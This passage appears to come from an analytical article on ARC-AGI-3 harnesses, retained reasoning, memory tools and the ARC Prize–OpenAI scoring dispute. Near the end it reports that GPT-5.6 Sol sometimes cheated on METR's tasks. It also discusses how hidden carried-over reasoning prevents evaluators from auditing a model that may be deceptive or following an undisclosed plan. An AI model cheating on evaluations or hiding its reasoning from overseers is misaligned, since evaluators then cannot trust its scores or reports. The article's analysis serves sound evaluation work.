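Other results for Qwen3 fit this explanation less well. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that retaining reasoning improved Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B by about 3 to 5% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, whereas Li's team found no benefit for Qwen3-8B on those tasks. Wisznia and colleagues tested four models, including Qwen3-8B, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. Without their earlier reasoning, all four models' rates of fully correct answers fell, by 9 to 23 percentage points. So a model can benefit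 from its old reasoning even if its usual format removes it.

A better test would be to train one copy of a model with its earlier reasoning and another without it, then run each copy in both kinds of harness. If OpenAI's explanation is right, the score of the copy trained without earlier reasoning should drop less when the harness discards that reasoning.

### When earlier reasoning hurts

If the model in the invented game wrongly concludes that the plate is decoration, retained reasoning carries this error into every later move. The model will look for another way to open the purple door, and may search for a long time because there isn't one. A model that started afresh could reconsider the plate.

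Some evidence suggests that language models are slow to give up early mistakes. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on tasks that a simulated user described either all at once or bit by bit. The models did 39% worse on average with the gradual descriptions. They often made assumptions early, tried to give a final answer too soon, and then relied on that answer too much. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models are capable enough and that the drop comes from misunderstandings between user and model. If so, the result is less relevant to ARC-AGI-3, which has no user to misunderstand.

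*Pigeonholing* (2026) shows a more direct effect of errors in the context. Seven open models answered multiple-choice science questions after seeing wrong answers from the user or from their own earlier turns. More than 75% of their wrong choices repeated one of those mistakes. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer, even an incorrect one.

Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning can protect a model from errors in its history. They had models keep a running total over many turns and put false totals into the history. Accuracy fell as the number of false totals rose, even in larger models, but not in models that reasoned before answering. An error in retained reasoning may be harder to reject than these false totals, which were bare numbers, because it comes with the model's own arguments for it.

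Even a conclusion that was correct at the time can mislead the model later. Mouseli and Moayedi took cases in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then told it that the lock had changed. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases when it had its notes and in 10 when it didn't. With both fresh reasoning and its notes, it moved the file in 21. In a repeat of the test, numbering the announcements so that the model could tell new ones from old ones halved these errors.

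*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) examined 100 cases in which an agent in a simulated household ignored what it had just observed. After acting, the agent formed a strong expectation of the result, and contrary evidence barely changed it. The researchers selected these cases because the agent had gone wrong, so they don't show how common the problem is.

False beliefs can last even longer in written memory. In *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli et al., 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 agents explored a simulated island for 30 hours with no assigned task. One agent recorded as fact that it couldn't place a certain rock, and discovered only by chance that it could. In later tests of what the agents had learned, removing a false belief from an agent's memory file improved its performance.

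Switching to `current_turn` for a few moves might stop the model from carrying forward an error in its retained reasoning, but withholding old reasoning can also cause problems. Li and colleagues also tested deleting only the reasoning from the first 40% of turns. R1-Distill-14B then repeated an identical tool call in 66.4% of its sessions, compared with 22.7% when they deleted all earlier reasoning and 16.8% when they deleted none. In one session, it listed the contents of the same folder 418 times.

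Much of the old reasoning in the context window may also be unnecessary. Wang and colleagues removed about 80% of the passages in their agent's old reasoning, choosing those that were most predictable to a second model. The average score rose slightly, from 0.699 to 0.718, and the agent used 25.5% fewer input tokens. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b solved 20 of 88 ScienceWorld tasks without any earlier reasoning and 3 with it, although the researchers' custom format for its history may have contributed to the difference.

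Retention should also be less useful when the goal changes. Wisznia and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a series of different tasks. It solved 17 of 96 new tasks when it carried its history and reasoning over from one task to the next, and 30 when it started each task from scratch. It did about as badly when it carried over only the visible history, so the old reasoning wasn't the main cause. This supports starting a new conversation for each ARC-AGI-3 game.

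The aims of an open-ended dialogue can shift partway through. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash in four kinds of dialogue. Retaining the model's reasoning worsened average results in social role-play, emotional support and persuading people to donate, but slightly improved them in bargaining.

### Four predictions

Anyone with API access could test the predictions of these explanations on the public games. The test should change only whether the model keeps its reasoning, whereas OpenAI's rerun also changed other things.

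The model should reason less on each move when it keeps its earlier reasoning. The reduction should be zero on the first move, when there is nothing to keep, then grow, and shrink again at the start of a level that introduces a new rule. OpenAI saw less reasoning per action in its rerun, but in the dialogue tests with Qwen3.8-Flash, retained reasoning reduced reasoning tokens per decision in two settings and increased them in the other two.

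The gains should be larger on later levels, which combine more rules, need longer plans and begin after more of the record has been lost. Mouseli and Moayedi found a larger benefit in longer episodes, which gives this some support. A fair test could start both versions from the same saved point on, say, level 4, with the same visible history, and count the actions each needs to finish the level. Comparing scores alone wouldn't be fair, because RHAE gives later levels more weight and only the better runs reach them.

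Good notes or another form of memory should recover part of the loss. If the model writes down that the plate swaps the doors, that the ring is probably the exit and that it is on its way back to the plate, it has most of what it needs. The quality of the notes should matter a lot. In the sixteen-turn file-system test, keeping Qwen3-8B's visible replies without its private reasoning didn't reduce its errors at all. By contrast, *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) had agents write the rules of each game as a program, and GPT-5.5 scored far higher this way than in the official harness.

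More thinking on each move should also recover part of the loss, as long as the relevant frames are still visible. In the second toy calculation, suppose the model inferred the rule three times before each move and used the majority answer. Each move would then be right about 97% of the time, and all ten about 75% of the time, compared with 35% for a single inference per move. Over the 100 moves of the first calculation, this would take 1.6 million tokens instead of 105,000. Extra thinking can't replace frames that are gone, so a higher reasoning effort should help more in the first 40 or so moves of a game than later. ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra at several effort levels provide a rough check of this, although they don't separate early moves from late ones.

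## Other forms of memory tried on ARC-AGI-3 and on other long tasks

If GPT-5.6 Sol did badly in the official harness because it kept losing what it had learned, other kinds of memory should help it too, even if they contain none of its private reasoning. A clean test would have one model play the same games with the same tools four times: with its private reasoning retained, with some other memory, with both, and with neither. Nobody has published all four scores, but several teams have compared one model with and without another kind of memory, and some of their gains come close to the 25-point gain in OpenAI's rerun.

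### A record without any reasoning

In the summer of 2025, ARC Prize held a competition on a six-game preview of the benchmark. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes an entry that had a complete memory but no language model. The program builds a map of each level as it plays. Each point on the map is a screen it has seen, and each arrow is an action it has tried there. Once it has tried everything promising on the current screen, it takes the shortest known route to a screen with an untried action.

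With 4,000 actions per game, the program solved 19 levels, compared with 9 for random play. In longer runs it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels. An agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write code solved 5 levels of the three private games, one fewer than random play. A bug made the program loop in the official evaluation, but the program still solved 12 levels and came third. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* lists the winner, StochasticGoose from Tufa Labs, with 18 levels.

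A good record therefore helps even a program with no understanding of the game. But this program uses far too many actions for the current scoring. The competition ranked entries by levels finished and allowed up to 96,000 actions per game, whereas ARC Prize now stops an agent at five times the human baseline. An agent has to infer the rules from a few tests to finish within that limit.

### Saved conclusions and routines

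On the day ARC-AGI-3 launched, the company Symbolica published a score of 36.08% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.6. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on another harness, describes Symbolica's agent, Arcgentica. A main agent delegates to four subagents called Explorer, Theorist, Tester and Solver, which all update a shared database of hypotheses and findings. The database holds much the same content as retained reasoning, but the model selects what goes into it and people can read it.

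Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares this result with 0.25% for Opus 4.6 on its own. The 0.25% matches the model's launch-week leaderboard score, which came from the harder hidden games, so the comparison probably exaggerates the gain somewhat. Arcgentica also changes more than the memory, because its four roles suggest a strategy of exploring, forming a theory and testing it before trying to win. Scores ranged from 97.6% on the game cn04 to 0.22% on BP35.

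Continual Harness, which researchers first used to play Pokémon, lets the model save routines as well as facts. It has four parts that can change during a game: the instructions, a list of facts and possible rules, a library of short Python programs called skills, and subagents. The playing model can edit the last three. A separate call to the model, the Refiner, rereads the raw record at intervals and after each finished level or lost game, then rewrites all four. Each saved fact has a confidence rating from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (repeatedly confirmed), which should help the model give up wrong ideas.

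*Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) reports a score of 20.54% on the public games with Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a cost of $774. The same model scored 8.25% at a cost of $5,674 in Hermes, another agent program that can save facts and skills. Only about 13 of the 18,717 tool calls in Hermes (0.07%) saved anything, and it kept writing useful programs and throwing them away. In Continual Harness, 62% of the game actions came from saved skills. The GPT models in ARC Prize's early tests similarly had a place to store notes but left none.

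Hermes finished more levels than Continual Harness, 70 compared with 64, but it used an average of 15.3 times the human number of actions, while Continual Harness used 1.48 times. Karten's stopping rules exaggerate this difference, because Continual Harness had to stop a level after five times the human number of actions, while Hermes could continue for up to 10,000 actions. Hermes's slowest levels raised its average but added almost nothing to its score, since a level finished with 15 times the human number of actions earns about 0.4%. The two programs also differ in their tools and instructions, so memory may not explain the whole gap.

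Tufa Labs won again in 2026 with a harness that uses rolling truncation, the method OpenAI had blamed for part of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The harness, The Duck, took first place in the first milestone of ARC Prize's competition for open-source systems (ARC Prize, 2026). It runs Qwen 3.6 27B, a small open model, and deletes the oldest messages whenever the context fills up. It presents the game as variables in a running Python session, which normally keeps its variables between commands, so the model can presumably keep results there after the messages are deleted.

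The second- and third-place entries used Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, with a "reflection memory" of the model's own notes. The second-place entry refreshed this memory about every ten steps. ARC Prize announced the ranking without scores, so we can't tell how much any of these memories helped. Tufa Labs attributes its gains to images and better models, and found that its hand-designed tools made the model play worse.

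### A complete log that the model can search

Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using only three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then tested the harnesses on the other public games. Duke University's harness lets the model search its own history with code. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of TR87 but left it at 0% on BP35. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as evidence that gains on games the designers have seen don't carry over to others.

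But TR87 wasn't one of the three games, so the harness worked on at least one game its designers hadn't seen. The model could have caused the failure on BP35, since Opus 4.6 scored almost zero on that game in Arcgentica too. Stronger models have since finished BP35 with other forms of memory.

PRO-LONG, also from Duke, develops the idea further. For every action, the harness logs the level, the score, the model's short plan, the action and the resulting frame in a text file. The file keeps everything, so neither the model nor the developer has to guess what will matter later. The model can search the file or write programs to analyze it. In the game s5i5, for example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote its own simulation, ran all the logged actions through it, and corrected a rule where the predicted frames differed from the recorded ones.

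Fox and colleagues compared the same coding agent with and without the log on the 25 public games, with up to 500 actions per game. GPT-5.5 averaged 24.0% without the log and 41.2% with it over five runs. The average gain across GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 was 18.0 points. With Opus 4.6, PRO-LONG reached 42.4%, only about 3 points above Arcgentica's score under the current rules, though PRO-LONG stores a full record and Arcgentica stores mostly conclusions.

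GPT-5.5's context probably didn't include its private reasoning from earlier turns in either condition. The harness sends a new user message after each batch of up to 20 actions, and by default the API drops GPT-5.5's earlier reasoning at that point. If so, the gain of 17 points came from a memory that contained no private reasoning. The log does include the plans and analyses in the model's visible replies, so it preserves some of the reasons for its moves as well as the moves.

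The log alone was not enough, however. Fox and colleagues also gave GPT-5.5 the full log but took away most of its tools.

| GPT-5.5's tools | Without the log | With the log |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files only | not tested | 23.1% |
| Reading and text search | not tested | 27.2% |
| Reading, text search and Python | not tested | 38.3% |
| All of these, plus writing and editing files | 24.0% | 41.2% |

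A model that could only read the log did no better than one that had every tool but no log, so the gain comes from combining memory with computation. A log can grow to 320,000 lines, too many to read through, so the model needs a way to search it. Python also lets the model simulate the game and look for a route. In m0r0, where the player moves two blocks through a maze, GPT-5.5 used Python to plan routes of more than 50 actions. It scored 100% on that game in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without the log.

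Notes mattered much less once the model had the log. When the harness erased the model's own files after every call, the score without the log fell from 24.0% to 19.9%, while the score with it barely changed (41.2% to 40.7%). Reducing the context limit from 244,000 to 64,000 tokens also didn't hurt PRO-LONG, which scored 44.3%, while the agent without the log got steadily worse. With a smaller limit, Codex summarizes the conversation more often, so details and any reasoning in it disappear sooner. PRO-LONG's results suggest this loss does little harm if the model can look things up elsewhere.

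Some games don't need a long memory. In cd82, the painting game OpenAI used to illustrate its rerun, GPT-5.5 did well both with and without the log. Its successful runs took a median of 213 actions with the log and 271 without it. Fox and colleagues explain that the current frame shows most of what the player needs to know. A coding agent with no special memory therefore solved a game that no frontier model had solved in ARC Prize's harness. Its tools, its larger context or the reasoning it keeps within a turn could each explain the difference.

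ARC Prize later tried GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, where the model wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and patrolling guards in the maze game tu93. ARC Prize considers such results the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers could not run code.

PRO-LONG also helped in NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent and a single game can take more than 10,000 actions. Each agent played the same dungeon five times, and PRO-LONG kept its log from one attempt to the next. The score estimates the chance that a human player who got equally far would go on to win. GPT-5.6's best score after five attempts averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, averaged 11.3% with the log and 5.1% without it. The log made only a modest difference on the first attempt, when there was no earlier game to look up.

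GPT-5.6 ran in Codex, which OpenAI says already retains reasoning and compacts long histories. The log still helped, at least with learning from earlier games.

### Exact copies of earlier frames

VISTA, a harness from MIT, gives the model images of the game and stores every frame outside the context. The model can retrieve any earlier frame, enlarge part of it, or read the exact colors of its pixels. It can also write reusable rules in one notes file and temporary plans in another. Unlike PRO-LONG, VISTA doesn't let the model write or run code. On the public games, Claude Opus 5 scored 100.00% with VISTA, compared with 40.68% in the official harness at a lower reasoning effort.

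The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort, adding VISTA's features one at a time. In the table, the first row is ARC Prize's result and the other scores are from *VISTA*.

| Change to the harness | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness with text frames | 13.33% | |
| Images instead of text | 47.32% | 33.99 |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.66% | 4.34 |
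| One continuous conversation with compaction | 65.82% | 14.16 |
| Two notes files | 70.05% | 4.23 |
| Stored frames that the model can inspect | 94.10% | 24.05 |
| Exact pixel colors | 99.00% | 4.90 |

The continuous conversation is the closest match to the two settings OpenAI changed. Before it was added, the harness still used one request per move and rolling truncation, like ARC Prize's. With it, the model made many moves in one conversation, which Codex compacted when necessary. This probably also kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, but the researchers didn't test that separately. The gain was 14 points, compared with 25 in OpenAI's rerun.

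The gain may have been smaller because images had already given the model a longer memory. An image takes only about 308 tokens, so a 200,000-token context holds about 650 images, compared with fewer than 50 text frames. When the researchers switched the complete VISTA harness back to text frames, the model played about as well, so it doesn't seem to need images to understand the games. The extra room could therefore plausibly explain much of the 34-point gain from images. However, the step that added images also replaced direct API access with Codex, and the researchers warn against treating the official score as part of the same controlled comparison.

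Of the later steps, storing frames produced the largest gain. The model already had notes, compaction and probably its private reasoning by then, so these apparently didn't replace an exact record. Stored frames let the model check details that a summary left out. In one game, it retrieved four frames from the previous 22 turns to reconstruct a map after the board had reset. But the same tool also helps the model see. In another case, the model enlarged three small blocks about 13 times to see which way they faced, so part of the 24 points may have nothing to do with memory.

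The smallest gains could be due to chance, because the researchers report three runs of the complete harness (99.00%, 98.90% and 99.23%) but no repeats for the intermediate steps, where scores may vary more. Halving the context limit to 100,000 tokens lowered VISTA's score by only 0.4 points. PRO-LONG had also worked with a smaller context.

Other systems store what they have learned as a program that predicts the next frame. The model tests the program against past moves and uses it to plan new ones. *VISTA* lists three such systems running GPT-5.6 Sol: Schema at 95.35%, Retrodict at 99.86% and Tycho at 100.00%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists 78.4% for OPINE-World, in which one agent plays while another rewrites the program and tries to find errors in it. A model can therefore get a near-perfect score on the public games with either images or programs as its memory.

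These scores overstate how well the systems would do on unfamiliar games. Developers could study the public games while building their harnesses, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 came out after the games did, so the models may have seen them in training. A memory can also contain the answers. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports a perfect score for an agent running on GPT-5.6 and introduces a playground in which agents compete on ARC-AGI-3 by learning from each other. An agent that starts with what another agent has learned about a game doesn't have to discover the rules itself. A comparison between two systems running the same model is therefore still unfair if one of them starts with the solutions.

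### Games that fit in the context window

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 70 games that also hide their rules and goals but show each position as short text. Most games fit in the context window. The basic harness sends the model the full history of moves and, where possible, its earlier reasoning. That reasoning takes the form of "thought signatures" for Google's models, "thinking signatures" for Anthropic's and encrypted reasoning items for OpenAI's, while many open models return it as readable text.

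Battleday and colleagues say this gives models the best chance of doing well, citing OpenAI's post. They followed OpenAI's advice but didn't test it, since they report no runs with the reasoning removed. Some models may also have been unable to use what the harness sent back. GPT-5.5, for example, would have kept its earlier reasoning only if each new position arrived as the result of a tool call.

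More elaborate harnesses didn't help on DiG-bench. On the 20 hardest games, Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better in PRO-LONG than in the basic harness, and Kimi K3 did no better in its own coding agent. Opus 5 didn't improve in Prime Agent, a harness that had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. This makes sense if those harnesses mainly help a model recover information it has lost. The basic harness had to delete old moves in only 6.1% of runs, so the models usually had the full record already.

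Another possible reason is that these were the hardest games, and a model that can't discover a game's rules will fail whatever memory it has. When Battleday and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro the rules, it won 69 of the 70 games instead of 18. Most models also played each game only once, so the comparison could have missed a small benefit from better memory.

Battleday's team also translated five ARC-AGI-3 games into short text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all five in about as many steps as people needed. The same model had scored 0.4% on the hidden games in ARC Prize's harness. The translation made the frames much smaller and removed the need to interpret a picture. The team's own harness also kept the model's reasoning. Any of these changes could have helped, and five games are too few to represent the benchmark.

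### Coding, search and customer service

Outside games, the most direct published comparison by another developer is MiniMax's test of its M2 model with and without retained reasoning. Retained reasoning raised M2's score by a relative 3% on fixing software bugs and 40% on finding obscure facts online.

This difference may depend on what the agent records outside its reasoning. A coding agent stores many of its conclusions in the files it edits, and can rerun the tests if it forgets the result. An agent searching the web may rule out a promising lead and record this only in its private reasoning. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that old reasoning matters less once an agent has written its conclusions into code or a file. A model that returns only the name of a button in ARC-AGI-3 is more like the agent searching the web.

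GPT-5.6 Sol's relative gain in OpenAI's rerun was much larger, at 188%, but that figure isn't directly comparable. It includes the effect of compaction and comes from a score that squares the model's efficiency.

The model also matters, as Li and colleagues found with eight open models. OpenAI reported a 5% gain for GPT-5 on TAUBench, far less than M2's 36% on a similar customer service test, although OpenAI was comparing its two developer interfaces.

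## ARC Prize's response and the two published scores

ARC Prize first responded to OpenAI's rerun by defending its procedure, saying that official scores use one standardized approach, without provider-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair. Co-founder François Chollet then conceded, in statements quoted by The Decoder, that API settings are acceptable if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and every API user can turn them on. He ruled out harnesses that are built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format.

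Retained reasoning and compaction meet both conditions. Chollet said ARC Prize had already talked at length with OpenAI about how best to test its models, "especially with regard to compaction." He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if each company's models run with different settings, but found this acceptable as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

The Decoder took this as a concession that the official test had put GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage. Chollet accepted OpenAI's settings as legitimate, but ARC Prize still had the official score of 7.8% on its list of results in November.

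Some cases are harder to decide under Chollet's rule. Compaction is a general feature, but a harness that triggered it at the end of every level would contain knowledge of how the games work. Running code is also a general feature that any developer can use, so Chollet's wording seems to allow it. But ARC Prize's testing policy leaves tools off by default and requires testers to declare any they turn on. It bans web search because a search could leak the hidden games.

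The condition that every user must be able to use a setting also excludes some results. The Next Web reports that OpenAI raised a published GPT-5.6 Sol score on another benchmark, ExploitBench, from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell.

### Did Claude models keep their reasoning?

The official comparison would have been clearly unfair if ARC Prize had returned private reasoning to Claude models but not to OpenAI's. The Decoder raises this possibility but doesn't settle it. Anthropic's API may have had features that the older OpenAI-style interface lacked, but that doesn't show ARC Prize used them.

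The available descriptions suggest that it didn't. ARC Prize says its Standard harness gives every provider's models the same minimal interface and leaves each model to choose what to preserve in its visible notes. The outside analysis *When the harness decides success* also describes the harness as returning only visible text. But ARC Prize wrote its description in September, after the dispute, and neither account specifically covers the July test of Claude Opus 5, so the public record doesn't settle the question. ARC Prize publishes its harness code and a configuration for each model, so an outsider could try to reconstruct what those requests contained.

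Even if ARC Prize treated the companies identically, the same rule deleted more of the early GPT and Gemini models' thinking, because those models put none of it in their replies. ARC Prize reduced this difference when it reworded the instruction in June, but a model trained to rely on retained reasoning may still write worse notes.

### The two harnesses

In early September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two sets of scores for the model. One came from the original program, now called the Standard harness, and the other from a new program, the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize said it would report both kinds of result from then on. In its testing policy, however, it writes only that it "may report" results under the two conditions, each clearly labeled.

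According to ARC Prize, the Standard score compares models when they all have the same simple interface, while the Provider Adapter score measures how well a model performs with the context features its provider designed for it. The Next Web describes the Provider Adapter as OpenAI's, but ARC Prize ran the test, and the adapter uses documented API features that any developer can call.

### GPT-6 Astra's scores and costs

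The table compares Astra's results on the 55 semi-private games, using scores and costs from ARC Prize. Costs are rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Gap in points | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
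| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |

At every effort level, the Provider Adapter harness gave a higher score than the Standard run, which cost between 1.5 and 2.5 times as much. All twelve runs exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy, so ARC Prize must have made an exception for Astra.

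Each game is worth 1.8 percentage points (100/55), and ARC Prize ran each test once. The Provider Adapter scores differ from each other by at most 3.2 points, less than the value of two games, so the result at high effort is not good evidence that Astra plays better at high than at max. The gaps between the two harnesses are at least 35.9 points, far too large to come from one or two games.

ARC Prize also compared speed and token use. It looked at both the public and the semi-private games, at all effort levels, and counted each game at each level as one "game-reasoning pair". Both harnesses solved 167 of these pairs. On those, the Provider Adapter harness used 49% fewer tokens in total and was about 3.66 times faster. (ARC Prize's wording leaves some doubt about whether the speed figure covers only these pairs, but The Next Web reads it that way.)

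If ARC Prize ran all 80 games at all six levels, there were 480 pairs, and the comparison covers about a third of them. It includes only the games that Astra could solve even with the Standard harness, which are probably the easier ones. The savings on the others could be larger or smaller.

The 49% saving is in total tokens, so it isn't comparable with the sixfold drop in OpenAI's rerun either, which counted only output tokens. Total tokens also include the input, and retained reasoning adds to the input on every request. This may also be why time fell by more than tokens did. A model writes output one token at a time but can process input much faster, so writing less reasoning saves more time than reading a shorter history.

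### Can more thinking replace memory?

From low to max effort, Astra's Standard score rose from 17.5% to 62.7%, while its Provider Adapter score rose only from 98.0% to 98.6%. This is roughly what one would expect if more thinking can make up for lost memory. At low effort, the Standard score was 80.5 points behind the Provider Adapter score, and raising the effort to max recovered about 45 of those points. Recovering the rest may require old frames that the harness had deleted.

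However, the flat Provider Adapter scores are weaker evidence than they look because they are so close to the maximum. At max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. An agent needs only about 7% fewer actions than the baseline to get the highest possible level score, so Astra could have used roughly twice as many actions at low effort as at max effort and still scored about 100%.

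The costs suggest that thinking also helped with the Provider Adapter harness. The run cost 35% more with effort set to none than at max, even though the model presumably wrote less per move. It probably needed more moves, each requiring another request. If so, longer thinking made Astra more efficient in a way that couldn't be seen in its score.

More thinking also tends to help on difficult tasks even when a model has kept all its earlier reasoning, so the rise in the Standard score could have more than one cause. A weaker model would give a better test. For example, if GPT-5.6 Sol scored around 40% with the Provider Adapter harness, that score would have enough room to rise to show whether extra effort helped less with that harness than with the Standard one.

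The Standard score of 35.2% with effort set to none doesn't fit the pattern. It is 17.7 points higher than the score at low effort, a difference equal to almost ten games, so luck is unlikely to explain it. With private reasoning off, Astra may have reasoned in its replies, which the harness kept. ARC Prize publishes replays of its runs on the public games, so anyone could check this by comparing the length of Astra's notes at different effort levels.

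GPT-5.6 scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to none. The Next Web concludes from this that the harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. That is true of these scores, but much of the gain could come from compaction, since there may have been no private reasoning to retain at that setting.

### Astra's notes

Astra recorded objects, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it had invented. ARC Prize describes the shorthand as algebraic. A few characters can replace a long description, though the shorthand isn't a full programming language.

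In the game s5i5, Astra wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for moving two mechanisms, which it identified by their color numbers. Another note from the same frame begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓)" and records the level, how far something had rotated, and the lengths of the mechanisms. In wa30, at frame 708, Astra wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the turn and the player's position, whether the player was carrying anything, and which way it faced.

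The wa30 note is 37 characters long, less than 1% of the 4,096 characters in a frame, so copying it from one reply to the next adds little text. The s5i5 note also preserves a plan, which a log of moves and frames would not.

ARC Prize had seen similar behavior in other models but found Astra's notes more precise and dense. In July, The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 had translated games into algebraic notation and formulated equations for reflections. Both models set a new record with the Standard harness, and good notes may be part of the reason. But the notes didn't fully replace what the Standard harness removed, since Astra still scored 36 points lower with it than with the Provider Adapter harness at the same effort.

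### Should a model have to keep its own notes?

The case for the Standard harness is that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to manage its own notes, because deciding what to remember is part of learning something new. If a model discovers what a button does but doesn't write it down, it has made a mistake, and a company's memory feature would hide that mistake without correcting it.

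The Standard harness also keeps the companies' engineering out of the comparison. With the Provider Adapter harness, one model may score higher than another just because its company's servers write better summaries. A company that can choose among many settings could also try them all and publish the highest score.

The Next Web quotes the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who call this practice benchmaxxing. It reports that OpenAI's draft announcement for GPT-6 Astra gave an ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at max effort, while the published post gave 99.99%, close to the result at high effort. Choosing the best of six effort levels made little difference here because all six scores were near the maximum, but it would have made a large difference with the Standard harness.

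OpenAI argues that no harness is neutral. Discarding a model's reasoning after each move is also a setting, which OpenAI doesn't use in ChatGPT or Codex. It recommends comparing models with the settings of those products, since the results will then better reflect real use. A company deciding whether to use GPT-5.6 Sol for a long task has little reason to care how the model performs when its reasoning is discarded after every step.

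The human comparison also supports OpenAI's side. If ARC Prize had erased the human testers' thoughts after each move and left them only what they had chosen to write down, the human baseline would surely have been worse.

Both arguments are good, but they support different uses of the score. The Standard harness is a fair test of whether a model can manage its own notes, and a high score is impressive because the model gets so little help. A low score is harder to interpret. It may mean that the model can't work out the rules, or that it worked them out and then lost them. Most readers in July wanted to know whether GPT-5.6 Sol could learn an unfamiliar game, and OpenAI's settings were more informative about that.

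Neither score shows that a model is generally intelligent. According to The Next Web, OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era based on Astra's 99.9%. ARC Prize considers the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that evidence that it is AGI was lacking. The games have fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike much of the real world.

### What evaluators can't read

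With the Standard harness, an evaluator can read everything that passes from one move to the next. The model's thinking on a given move may be private, but it can affect later moves only through the visible reply or the action. With the Provider Adapter harness, the model also carries forward reasoning and summaries that only the provider can read. ARC Prize says "we don't see" this preserved reasoning.

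Mistakes are harder to explain in a Provider Adapter run because some of the model's reasoning is hidden. ARC Prize built ARC-AGI-3 partly for auditing models, and its study of 160 replays relied on comparing a model's written reasoning with a correct strategy for each game. If a model kept clicking the wrong object in a Provider Adapter run, the replay would show the clicks, but it might not show whether the model had misread a frame, kept an old mistake in its reasoning, or lost a detail in a summary. An evaluator could ask the model to explain itself, but could not check its answer against the hidden text.

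Astra made few mistakes with this harness, so the loss mattered little for its ARC-AGI-3 results. It would matter more in a test of whether a model is deceptive or is following a plan it hasn't disclosed. An evaluator running such a test wants to know what the model carries from one step to the next, and the setup that makes the model most capable also hides the most of this information.

### How one setup can underestimate a model

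An evaluator who used only the Standard harness would instead underestimate the model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with that harness, but later scored 99% on the public games with VISTA, which gave it images, notes and stored frames. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the public games are a different set and VISTA's designers could study them. Even so, 7.8% was far below the limit of what the model could do. Underestimating a model is dangerous in a safety test, where a low score can be a reason to release it with fewer safeguards.

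METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, had a related problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated on the tasks, and its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
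|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although both cover the same attempts by the same model. A single published number would not have shown this difference, which comes from scoring, not memory. METR adds that the wording of the instructions and the prompts in its own harness can also affect how often a model cheats.

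Testing a model with its best settings also has limits. Some developers still use programs that drop the reasoning between requests. For them, Astra's 99.9% would be a poor guide to the model's performance, and the Standard score would be more useful.

### The leaderboard in December 2026

Several newer models now score close to 100%. ARC Prize's list of results, which runs to November 20, gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and doesn't label the harness. For some models, readers can tell the two kinds of score apart using the results ARC Prize released on December 4.

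| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | none listed |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | none listed |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
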